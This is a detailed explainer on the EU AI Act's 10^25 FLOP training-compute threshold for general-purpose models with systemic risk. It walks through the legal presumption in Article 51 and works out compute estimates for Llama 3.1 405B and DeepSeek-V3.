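# AI models near the EU's 10^25 FLOP line and disputes over how to classify them

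## What the 10^25 line is and what crossing it changes

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of its rules concern particular uses of AI, such as hiring or policing. Its fifth chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Gemini, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Anyone who develops such a model and puts it on the EU market is a "provider" and must meet some basic duties, mostly documentation. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", must do a good deal more.

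In practice, a model's classification depends mostly on its training compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in the upper class, models with systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Meta disclosed 3.8×10^25 operations for Llama 3.1 405B, almost four times the threshold. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 with about 3.3×10^24 operations, a third of the threshold, and the model still matched the leading models of its day.

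### What the number counts

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The line is 10^25 of these steps, or a one followed by 25 zeros. An AI chip of the 2024 generation has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 steps per second, so a single chip would need 10^10 seconds, a little over 300 years, to reach the line. Ten thousand such chips would need about twelve days at peak speed, and longer in practice because chips run below their peak during training. The Act's figure counts the total number of steps, regardless of how fast the provider's computers perform them.

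A language model consists largely of adjustable numbers called parameters. It processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to improve later predictions. Each token requires some arithmetic for the parameters that process it. Training compute, the total number of operations, is therefore typically proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of text, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain. The Guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

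Pre-training is the long first run on a very large body of data, which gives a model its general abilities. Post-training is the work that follows, such as further training on sample answers, or reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The Act counts *cumulative* training compute, so post-training adds to the total. The Commission also treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run starts as part of the same model's life. A provider whose first estimate falls below 10^25 should therefore keep tracking the total, even after release, since later training can push the model over the threshold.

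### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers were mainly concerned with what a model can do, which is difficult to know in advance. Developers and users often discover the full range of a model's abilities only once it is on the market. Compute is easier to estimate early. A company has to reserve chips before a large training run, so it knows roughly how many operations the run will use, and a regulator can ask for that figure before there is a finished model to test. Compute also reflects both the size of the model and the amount of data in a single number, so the law doesn't need a separate limit for each.

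Compute approximates a model's capability but does not measure it directly. According to the Act's preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, compute was "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" when the Act entered into force. Compute is the amount of arithmetic that went into a model. A developer with better algorithms or cleaner data can get a stronger model from the same amount, and a careless developer can waste much of it.

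The Commission allows for this weakness at a lower line, 10^23 FLOP, which its Guidelines treat as only an indication that a model is general-purpose. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, and a model below 10^23 can be general-purpose if it is versatile enough. At 10^25, the facts about a model can also override the compute count, but only through a legal procedure.

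### How Article 51 works

*Article 51*, in the European Commission's online text, sets out two ways for a model to enter the upper class. The first is to have "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The second is for the Commission to designate the model as having equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact, based on the criteria in Annex XIII. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

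The number 10^25 appears only in the second paragraph, where the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. Those capabilities place the model in the upper class. A provider can rebut the presumption by showing, with its notification, that its model's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models, but the burden of proof is on the provider. It cannot rely on its safety measures for this, because in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still presents the risks that the safeguards are there to contain.

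Article 51 does not presume that a model below the 10^25 line, such as one trained with 9×10^24 FLOP, is weak or harmless. **The law defines a model with systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, not by the 10^25 line.** The Commission expects the level of capability that counts as high-impact to change as models improve, whereas a model's training compute is fixed once training ends.

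The Commission currently applies Article 51 more narrowly than it is written. Take a model that used 8×10^24 FLOP and equals the best models on the market. Read literally, the article's first paragraph puts it in the systemic-risk class without a Commission decision. But the article requires that the model's capabilities be evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", which the Commission still has to specify in delegated acts (secondary laws that the Act empowers it to make). Until it does, its Guidelines recognise only two triggers for notification, both based on compute. These are the 10^25 line and a related rule for modified models. In its FAQ, the Commission says it does not expect providers below the line to notify it or carry the extra duties unless it has designated their model.

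If a model is above the line, its provider has to show that it does not belong in the upper class, and if it is below the line, the Commission has to show that it does. Most disputes about particular models depend on who has to make that case. Someone who says that DeepSeek-V3 is outside the upper class because of its compute is right about what the Commission expects of DeepSeek for now, but that does not establish under the Act that the model is less than advanced.

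Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold, or add benchmarks and other indicators, when this is necessary to keep up with the state of the art. Its examples of what might require a change are better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the line within months, and that experts and EU governments had asked for an update but the Commission had not committed to one. Two months earlier, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) had described an internal Commission note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. The Commission meant to postpone work on the systemic-risk criteria, among other items. That delay matters more for models below the line, since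 compute alone does not classify them as systemic-risk models.

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, but did not change the 10^25 line. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Commission's consolidated text of that date marks no change in Article 51, and *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the whole Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows no substantive changes to Articles 51 to 55.

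### What changes for a provider above the line

A provider's first duty is to notify the Commission. *Article 52*, as published by the European Commission, requires it to do so "without delay" and at most two weeks after its model meets the requirement or the provider learns that it will. The two weeks can therefore start before training does. The Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before a large pre-training run and to notify it based on that estimate. The notice must give the compute figure to two significant digits and explain the method behind it. A provider that contests the classification must still meet the full duties while the Commission considers its arguments. If a provider doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model itself and may fine the provider for failing to notify.

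The provider must also meet the extra duties in Article 55. It must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. It must assess and reduce systemic risks at the EU level. It must document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. It must also protect the model and the machines it runs on against theft and intrusion.

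Providers of open-source models also lose an exemption if their model is classified as posing systemic risk. The Act otherwise spares them some of the usual documentation duties, provided the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model and the parameters are public.

| Duty | Open-source model outside the upper class | Other model outside the upper class | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
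| Technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security (Article 55) | No | No | Yes |

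Meta and DeepSeek both let anyone download their models' parameters, so the open-source exemption is relevant to both. Meta can't claim it for Llama 3.1 405B as long as the model counts as one with systemic risk, however open its licence is. DeepSeek can claim it for DeepSeek-V3 if the model's licence meets the conditions, but would lose it if the model were designated as one with systemic risk.

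Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code written by independent experts, or by arguing that their alternative method is adequate. Formal technical standards would give them stronger legal protection. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated by its research service in October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked the standards bodies to write any for these models.

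### When the duties apply

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The article on fines did not apply until 2 August 2026, as the legal text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows, so for the first year the Commission could not penalise providers for breaching those duties. The Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, but the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* still lists the original dates for general-purpose models.

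Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, order a provider to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it prefers to talk with providers first and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

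Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This deadline covers Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, and DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. It can also cover some newer releases. The European Commission treats all versions that a provider derives from one pre-training run as the same model, and it notes that a version with a new name may therefore still have its predecessor's deadline. Outsiders often cannot tell when this applies, because providers rarely publish which run a release came from.

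### What makes a model borderline

The simplest borderline case is a model whose training compute is close to 10^25 FLOP. If an outside researcher estimates 9×10^24 FLOP and could be wrong by a fifth in either direction, the true figure is between 7.2×10^24 and 1.08×10^25, so the estimate doesn't show which side of the line the model is on. Better information would settle the question, and the provider may already have it in its training records.

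People can agree on the records of a model's computation and still disagree about its status until a rule settles which operations count. Suppose a company uses 8×10^24 FLOP to train a model and another 3×10^24 to run a second model that writes synthetic data (AI-generated training text) for it. If the synthetic data counts, the total is 1.1×10^25 and the company has to notify. If it doesn't, the total is 8×10^24, which is below the line.

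A model can also have an undisputed compute count that does not match its capabilities. DeepSeek-V3, the standard example, is well below the line but was among the leading models when it was released. Llama 3.1 405B is now the opposite case, at almost four times the line but far behind the most advanced models after more than two years of newer releases. More careful counting would not settle either case, because the disagreement is about the legal test itself, which compares a model with the most advanced ones. The Commission, and ultimately the Court of Justice, decides that question.

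## Counting the operations in Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B is unusually easy to place against the 10^25 line because Meta published every number needed for the calculation. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the model's size (405 billion parameters), the amount of training text (15.6 trillion tokens) and the resulting compute (3.8×10^25 FLOP). The model card, a short technical description published with the model, adds the number of hours the chips ran. An outsider can therefore calculate the total from the parameter and token counts, then check it against the chip hours.

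### Counting from parameters and tokens

Most parameters in a language model are weights. The model multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, meaning that it uses all of its parameters for every token. The forward pass, which predicts the next token, therefore takes about two operations per parameter.

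Training also needs a backward pass, which runs from the model's output back to its input and works out how to reduce the error in the prediction. It makes two calculations for each weight. One finds how the error would change if the weight were slightly different, which tells the training algorithm how to adjust it. The other finds how the error would change if the number coming into the weight were different, which the preceding layer needs for its own calculation. Each takes a multiplication and an addition, so the backward pass costs four operations per parameter and the two passes together cost six. If P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, training compute C is roughly:

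C ≈ 6 × P × D

For Llama 3.1 405B this gives:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is the figure Meta reports. The European Commission gives the same formula for large dense models in the annex to its Guidelines. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parameters, so for such a model P must be the number of active parameters.

The formula omits some operations. One is adjusting the parameters, which adds very little computation per token because Meta did it only once per batch, and a batch held 16 million tokens for most of the run. A larger omission is attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the ones before it. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer. Meta trained mostly on sequences of about 8,000 tokens, then used roughly 800 billion tokens to extend the model's context window to 128,000 tokens.

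*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared the simple formula with a detailed count that allows for text length. The detailed count came to 4.06×10^25 FLOP, about 6% more. The chipmaker NVIDIA's benchmarking guide for this model puts one training sequence of 8,192 tokens at 2.17×10^16 operations. At that rate, Meta's 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 1.9 billion such sequences, would take 4.1×10^25 operations.

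### Counting from the chips

The other method ignores the model's design and looks only at the hardware:

C = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that a training run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips wait for data from memory and some calculations can't start until others have finished. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60% for language models.

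Meta's model card reports 30.84 million GPU-hours for the 405B model on NVIDIA's H100 chips. A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour, so this figure already combines the number of chips with the time. Meta used up to 16,384 chips at once, and at that number the run would have lasted about 78 days. An H100 has a peak speed of 989×10^12 FLOP per second in BF16, the 16-bit number format that Meta used. The Llama paper reports utilisation of 38% to 43%, depending on the setup, with 41% for ordinary training on 16,384 chips. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so the calculation is:

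(30.84 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.41 ≈ 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP

The result is 4.2×10^25 at 38% utilization and 4.7×10^25 at 43%. These totals are 10% to 25% higher than Meta's figure, partly because the simple formula omits attention and probably also because of lost time. The run stopped 466 times during one 54-day period, mostly because of faulty hardware, and Meta says only that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. If the GPU-hours include the stoppages and the useful share was exactly 90%, the estimate falls from 4.5×10^25 to 4.05×10^25, almost the same as the detailed count. The match is partly luck, since the true share could be 92% or 96%, but it shows that the two methods are compatible.

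The model card's total of 39.3 million GPU-hours is too high for the hardware calculation because it also covers the 8B and 70B models. NVIDIA also lists a peak speed of 1,979×10^12 FLOP per second for the H100, but that is for a less precise 8-bit format, and using it here would double the answer. The Commission counts every operation equally regardless of precision, so the number format matters only for choosing the right peak speed.

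| Method | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the line |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.8×10^25 | 3.8 |
| Detailed count by Erben and colleagues | 4.06×10^25 | 4.1 |
| NVIDIA's figure per sequence, multiplied up | 4.1×10^25 | 4.1 |
| Hardware, 38% utilisation | 4.2×10^25 | 4.2 |
| Hardware, 41% utilisation | 4.5×10^25 | 4.5 |
| Hardware, 43% utilisation | 4.7×10^25 | 4.7 |

### Why the accounting doesn't matter here

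Every method puts the model's training compute at about four times the 10^25 FLOP line. The hardware estimate would fall to 10^25 only if utilisation had been about 9%, less than half the bottom of the usual range. The error margin the Commission allows in providers' estimates is far too small to bring the model under the line.

Pre-training alone exceeds the line, so disputes about which other operations count can't bring the model below it. Meta put the model through six rounds of post-training and published no compute figure for them, but such work can take very little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate about 5×10^20 FLOP for one post-training step in Tülu 3 405B, a model that other developers built from Llama. That is roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used in the original training. Meta's paper also leaves it unclear whether the 15.6 trillion training tokens include the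 800 billion long-text tokens. If they don't, the simple formula adds another 1.9×10^24 FLOP.

The same arithmetic gives conflicting results for the 70B model in the family. Its 70 billion parameters and roughly 15 trillion training tokens give 6.3×10^24 FLOP, clearly below the line. But the model card reports 7.0 million GPU-hours, which at 41% utilisation comes to 1.02×10^25, just above it. Meta didn't publish the 70B model's utilisation, so the 41% is the 405B model's figure. A utilisation of about 25% would reconcile the two results and is well within the usual range, so the 70B model is probably below the line, though an outsider with only the GPU-hours could easily have placed it above.

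### A downloadable model in the upper class

Few developers published compute figures when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. Erben and colleagues call publishing one unusual, and add that developers who do often don't explain how they got it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists older figures of 3.14×10^23 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 2.5×10^24 for Google's PaLM, both below the EU's 10^25 line. Llama 3.1 405B used about 15 times as much compute as PaLM.

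The case was surprising because the model was also free to download, while the best-known models of 2024 were closed and available only through their developers' own services. Meta's own documentation put the model far over the line, and the press noticed within days. Calviño (2024), in *The EU AI Act might prevent Meta from implementing their AI models*, quoted the 3.8×10^25 figure and warned that the law could keep Llama 3.1 out of Europe. That warning was too strong, since the upper class brings extra duties and not a ban. But Calviño was right about the classification, and could be sure of it only because Meta had published the number. Outsiders had to estimate the figure for competitors that published nothing.

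Meta also knew the figure well before it had a model, because it started from a compute budget and chose the model's size to fit. It trained many small models, each with at most 10^22 FLOP, and measured which combination of parameters and tokens worked best at each budget. Extending that trend to 3.8×10^25 FLOP pointed to 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, very close to what Meta then built. A provider that plans this way has its estimate ready before training starts, which is when the Commission wants it.

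### Meta's legal position

Meta has until 2 August 2027 to bring the model into compliance because it released the model on 23 July 2024 and evidently offered it in the EU from the start. The licence hosted with the model on Hugging Face names Meta Platforms Ireland as the licensor for users in the European Economic Area.

The Commission also makes some allowance for older models. Providers don't have to retrain them or make them "unlearn" data where that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden. Nor do they have to reconstruct training data information that no longer exists, but they must disclose and justify such gaps in their copyright policy and their public summary of the training content.

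Meta can't use the open-source exemption while the model is classed as having systemic risk, and Llama's licence probably wouldn't qualify anyway. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 3.1 came out must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. Under the European Commission's Guidelines, this kind of user limit stops a licence from counting as free and open-source.

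The problem with the licence matters because Meta might be able to get the model out of the systemic-risk class. When it notifies the Commission, it could argue that a model from 2024 no longer matches the most advanced ones. If the Commission agreed, the extra duties in Article 55 would no longer apply, but Meta would still have to produce the technical documentation that providers of truly open-source models can skip. It would also have to produce this documentation for the 8B and 70B models if they are below the line, since they have the same licence.

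Meta has publicly objected to the EU's rules, but not to the operation count for Llama 3.1 405B. In July 2024 it said it would not release an upcoming multimodal Llama, which also handles images, audio and video, in the EU. Its spokesperson blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model*. Meta did not withhold Llama 3.1 405B, which handles only text.

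A year later Meta refused to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainties and went beyond the scope of the Act, according to Particle.news' *Meta Rejects EU Voluntary AI Code Ahead of August 2 Enforcement*. The Commission expects providers that don't follow the code to explain how their own measures meet the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code's measures one by one. It also warns that these providers may receive more requests for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

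Meta has since become less clear about whether it will keep publishing its best models. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September 2026, it would not say whether it would make the parameters public. If the model is in the upper class, the open-source exemption gives Meta no reason to publish them.

### What an old count says about capability

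Classifying Llama 3.1 405B by its compute gave the right result in July 2024. The *Llama 3.1-405B* page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists a capability score of 128, which combines the results of many tests. The model ranked second of the 67 tracked at the time. OpenAI's leading model of May 2024 also scored 128, and Anthropic's of June 2024 scored 130. A model that close to the top plausibly had "high-impact capabilities" in the Act's sense.

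Llama 3.1 405B now ranks 169th of 248, and the best models score above 170. It gets 51% right on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, while the best result is 97%. On Cybench, which tests hacking skills and so bears more directly on systemic risk, it solves 8% of the tasks and the best model solves 93%.

Some much smaller models have caught up with Llama 3.1 405B on easier tests. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) lists compute and scores for several models before post-training. By that paper's count, Google's Gemma 3 27B used 3.3×10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama's total, and OLMo 2 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, used 1.3×10^24, about a thirtieth.

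| Model before post-training | Training compute (FLOP) | BoolQ | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8×10^25 | 80.0% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 3.3×10^24 | 87.3% | 83.0% |
| OLMo 2 32B (2025) | 1.3×10^24 | 82.8% | 83.9% |

BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous word refers to. Both smaller models beat Llama on BoolQ and come within four points of it on WinoGrande. This is fairly weak evidence, because Meta ran its own tests with its own software, so small differences mean little, and neither benchmark is hard enough to reveal much about dangerous abilities.

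Meta released Llama 3.3 70B in December 2024, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens (Willison, 2024), which again works out at 6.3×10^24 FLOP. A guide from the engineering school VIPS recommends it over the 405B model for almost every practical use in 2026, because better post-training closed the gap. This is advice to developers and not a measurement, but it means that a model below the 10^25 line can now replace one trained with about four times that much compute.

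Compute still ranks models fairly well when they come from the same period and use similar methods. Meta trained the three Llama 3.1 models in similar ways on similar data, and the larger ones are clearly better. On GPQA, the 8B model scored 30.4%, the 70B model 41.7% and the 405B model 50.7%. But compute is a poor way to compare models released years apart, which the 10^25 line does by holding every model, old or new, to one fixed number.

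The Act's test is relative, so Llama 3.1 405B can stop being among the most advanced models without becoming any weaker. People can still use it to do whatever harm they could in 2024, and Meta can't take back the copies they have downloaded, but the extra duties protect people less once anyone can download something stronger.

Erben and colleagues would use compute to pick out only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and suggest raising the line in step with training compute, which grows about four to five times a year. Had the line risen fourfold in the Act's first year, it would have reached 4×10^25 in August 2025, slightly above Meta's figure for Llama 3.1 405B. France and Germany also wanted a higher line, to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Raising the line would put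 ageing models like Llama 3.1 405B below it, but would also leave it further above strong models that need little compute.

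## Why DeepSeek-V3 counts as below the line

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published nearly everything needed to calculate DeepSeek-V3's training compute. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, used 2.788 million GPU-hours on NVIDIA H800 chips, and did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit number format.

These inputs give the usual count of 3.3×10^24 FLOP. An outsider could mistakenly use either of two other calculations from the same inputs. One gives 6.0×10^25 FLOP, which is six times the line, and the other gives 9.9×10^24, which is just under it.

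### How a mixture-of-experts model works

DeepSeek-V3, unlike Llama 3.1 405B, is a mixture-of-experts model. In 58 of its 61 layers, much of the arithmetic happens in "experts", blocks of parameters that have the same shape but learn different values. Each of these layers has one shared expert that processes every token and 256 others. For each token, a small component called a router scores the 256 and selects eight to process it. The model combines the results from the shared expert and these eight, then passes them to the next layer. It does no arithmetic for the other 248 experts.

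The router chooses experts separately for each token in each layer, so over a training run every expert processes some of the text, about one token in 32 on average.

These experts hold nearly all of the model's parameters. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* checks this from the model's public configuration file:

58 layers × 256 experts × 3 × 2,048 × 7,168 ≈ 654 billion parameters

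The last three numbers describe a single expert, which has three tables of weights, each 2,048 by 7,168. About 17 billion parameters are outside the 256 experts, and the model uses these for every token. It also uses eight of the 256 experts for each token, which is a thirty-second of the 654 billion expert parameters, or about 20 billion. The total is 37 billion, which is DeepSeek's figure for the active parameters.

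The design greatly reduces the arithmetic needed for training. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek staff, puts training at 250 billion operations per token for DeepSeek-V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen 72B, a dense model with about a ninth of DeepSeek-V3's parameters, needs 394 billion.

### Active or total parameters

Llama has only one parameter count to put into the formula 6 × P × D. DeepSeek-V3 has two, and the choice between them decides which side of the line it is on:

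Active: 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Total: 6 × (671 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The second result is 18 times the first and would mean that DeepSeek-V3 took more compute to train than Llama 3.1 405B. It is wrong because the formula assumes six operations per parameter for every token, and an expert that doesn't receive a token performs none of them. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the operations that involve active parameters.

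Someone might object that training adjusts all 671 billion parameters, so all of them should count. They do count, but only for the tokens that reach them. Each of the 256 experts in a layer trains on about a thirty-second of the text, or 460 billion tokens. Counting this way gives the same total:

6 × [(17 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) + (654 × 10^9) × (0.46 × 10^12)] ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Only the adjustment at the end of each batch can change every parameter at once. DeepSeek's batches held about 63 million tokens, so the run had roughly 235,000 of these adjustments. Even at 20 operations per parameter each time, they would add only about a millionth to the total compute.

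The general method in the annex to the European Commission's Guidelines multiplies the number of passes through the model by the number of operations in one full pass. For DeepSeek-V3, those operations come from the active parameters. The annex also prints the short formula with P as the *total* number of parameters and doesn't mention mixture-of-experts models, which could mislead a reader, but it offers that formula only for some large dense models.

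A better argument for the larger number is that total parameters may indicate more about what a model can do, since an expert that is inactive for one token still stores something the model uses for another. But this would be a reason to regulate by model size, and Article 51(2) sets its threshold in operations.

The simple formula slightly undercounts training compute. It gives 222 billion operations per token, while Zhao and colleagues, who also count attention at a text length of 4,096 tokens, get 250 billion. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, the higher figure gives 3.7×10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek also trained an extra module that predicts one token further ahead, but it has one layer, compared with 61 in the main model, so it can add only a few per cent.

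### Checking the count against the chips

The H800 is a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made to comply with US export controls. According to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), it has the same computational power as the H100 but lower network bandwidth. It therefore has the H100's peak speeds of 989×10^12 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 1,979×10^12 in 8-bit.

The hardware formula also needs a utilisation figure. The European Commission uses 50% in both of the hardware examples in its annex. With that percentage and the 8-bit peak speed, DeepSeek's GPU-hours give:

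(2.788 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (1,979 × 10^12) × 0.5 ≈ 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP

This number combines DeepSeek's hours with the Commission's example percentage, as an outsider might, but neither DeepSeek nor the Commission has put it forward. It is within 1% of the line. Using the 16-bit peak instead gives 5.0×10^24, half as much.

The 8-bit result is three times the count from active parameters, which suggests that one of the inputs is wrong. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the hardware estimate was, on average, about 1.4 times the other. They also cite earlier work in which the two estimates were within a factor of two of each other, even when researchers had to guess some of the inputs.

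The bad input is the 50%. The Commission chose it to illustrate the formula on two models of about a billion parameters each, and the formula itself calls for the utilisation that the provider actually achieved. Zhao and colleagues measured this for DeepSeek-V3. Each chip managed 385×10^12 FLOP per second, which is 38.9% of the 16-bit peak and only 19.5% of the 8-bit peak. With the measured speed, the calculation becomes:

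(2.788 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (385 × 10^12) ≈ 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek spent 2.664 million of the GPU-hours on pre-training, 119,000 on teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 on post-training. The pre-training hours alone give 3.7×10^24 FLOP, the same as the figure calculated from 250 billion operations per token.

That match doesn't independently confirm the operation count. Developers normally calculate a chip's achieved speed by multiplying the tokens it processes per second by the operations per token, so the 385×10^12 figure already includes that count. The check does test the pace of the run. Zhao and colleagues report that 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours, almost exactly what DeepSeek had disclosed five months earlier.

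A comparison with Meta is stronger evidence because it uses another company's data. Llama 3.1 405B took 11 times as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek-V3 and, by the simple formula, 11.5 times as many operations, so the two companies got about the same number of operations per GPU-hour. If DeepSeek-V3 had used 9.9×10^24 FLOP, DeepSeek would have needed well over twice Meta's rate, even though its chips had slower connections.

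| Method | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the line |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × active parameters × tokens | 3.3×10^24 | 0.33 |
| 250 billion operations per token × tokens | 3.7×10^24 | 0.37 |
| GPU-hours at the measured speed | 3.9×10^24 | 0.39 |
| GPU-hours, 16-bit peak, 50% utilisation | 5.0×10^24 | 0.50 |
| GPU-hours, 8-bit peak, 50% utilisation | 9.9×10^24 | 0.99 |
| 6 × total parameters × tokens | 6.0×10^25 | 6.0 |

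The first three rows are reliable and differ mainly in what they include. The 3.3×10^24 figure covers only the parameters' arithmetic in pre-training, while the 3.9×10^24 figure adds attention and the later stages. Also counting attention comparisons with later tokens, which the model ignores, raises the measured speed to 432×10^12 and the total to 4.3×10^24. The European Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%. Adding 30% to the 4.3×10^24 total gives 5.6×10^24, still well below the line.

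### Why the chips ran so far below their peak

Epoch AI found DeepSeek's low utilisation more puzzling than its low costs, and traced it to communication between chips. DeepSeek spread the experts over many chips, so most tokens had to be sent from one chip to another. In each of the 58 layers, a token's intermediate values (7,168 numbers of 16 bits each) had to reach eight experts, which comes to about 10^20 bytes over the whole run. Epoch AI calculated that this transfer alone would take more than 11 days if all of it went over the cluster's slower links. The results also had to be sent back, and the backward pass needed its own transfers, so communication could have taken longer than the 55-day run itself.

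DeepSeek avoided much of this by sending data while the chips were calculating, and by limiting each token to experts in at most four groups of eight chips. But according to Zhao and colleagues, up to 20 of each H800's processing units still handled communication instead of arithmetic during training. Their timings also show that the chips were idle for about a tenth of each training step while they waited for one another.

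DeepSeek also kept some of the arithmetic in higher precision, which put the 8-bit peak out of reach. Even the 8-bit part needed frequent rescaling to stay accurate, which meant moving data back and forth inside the chip.

Outsiders had to guess the utilisation, and their estimates varied widely. A commenter in *Artemium's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, assumed 40% of a somewhat lower 8-bit peak, which gives 5.6×10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI first put utilisation at 23% because it assumed DeepSeek had a slower variant of the H800. Zhao and colleagues later identified the variant as the faster one, which lowers Epoch AI's figure to about 17% but doesn't change the operation count.

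*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a later Epoch AI study of AI companies' budgets, assumes 15% to 35% utilization for pre-training. At the 8-bit peak, this gives between 3.0×10^24 and 7.0×10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3. All of these guesses are below the line, but the spread is wide enough that a model with twice DeepSeek-V3's GPU-hours could fall on either side.

Erben and colleagues suggest averaging the results of the two methods, using the geometric mean in the body of their study and the harmonic mean in its annex. The geometric mean of 3.3×10^24 and the inflated 9.9×10^24 is 5.7×10^24, and the harmonic mean is 4.9×10^24. Either average would have kept DeepSeek-V3 below the line, though it is better to find the wrong input than to average a result based on it.

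### Why 8-bit operations count in full

Arithmetic in 8-bit formats is much coarser than in 16-bit formats, because eight bits allow only 256 different patterns for each value, compared with 65,536 for sixteen bits. The European Commission's rule still counts an 8-bit operation in full, not as half of a 16-bit one.

The law counts lower-precision operations in full because they train a model nearly as well. According to Erben and colleagues, a model trained in 32-bit precision performs only marginally better than one trained in 16-bit with the same number of operations. DeepSeek compared 8-bit with 16-bit training on two smaller models, with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, and measured a relative loss of accuracy below 0.25%. If each 8-bit operation counted as half, a developer could switch a 1.5×10^25 FLOP run to 8-bit and report 7.5×10^24 for practically the same model.

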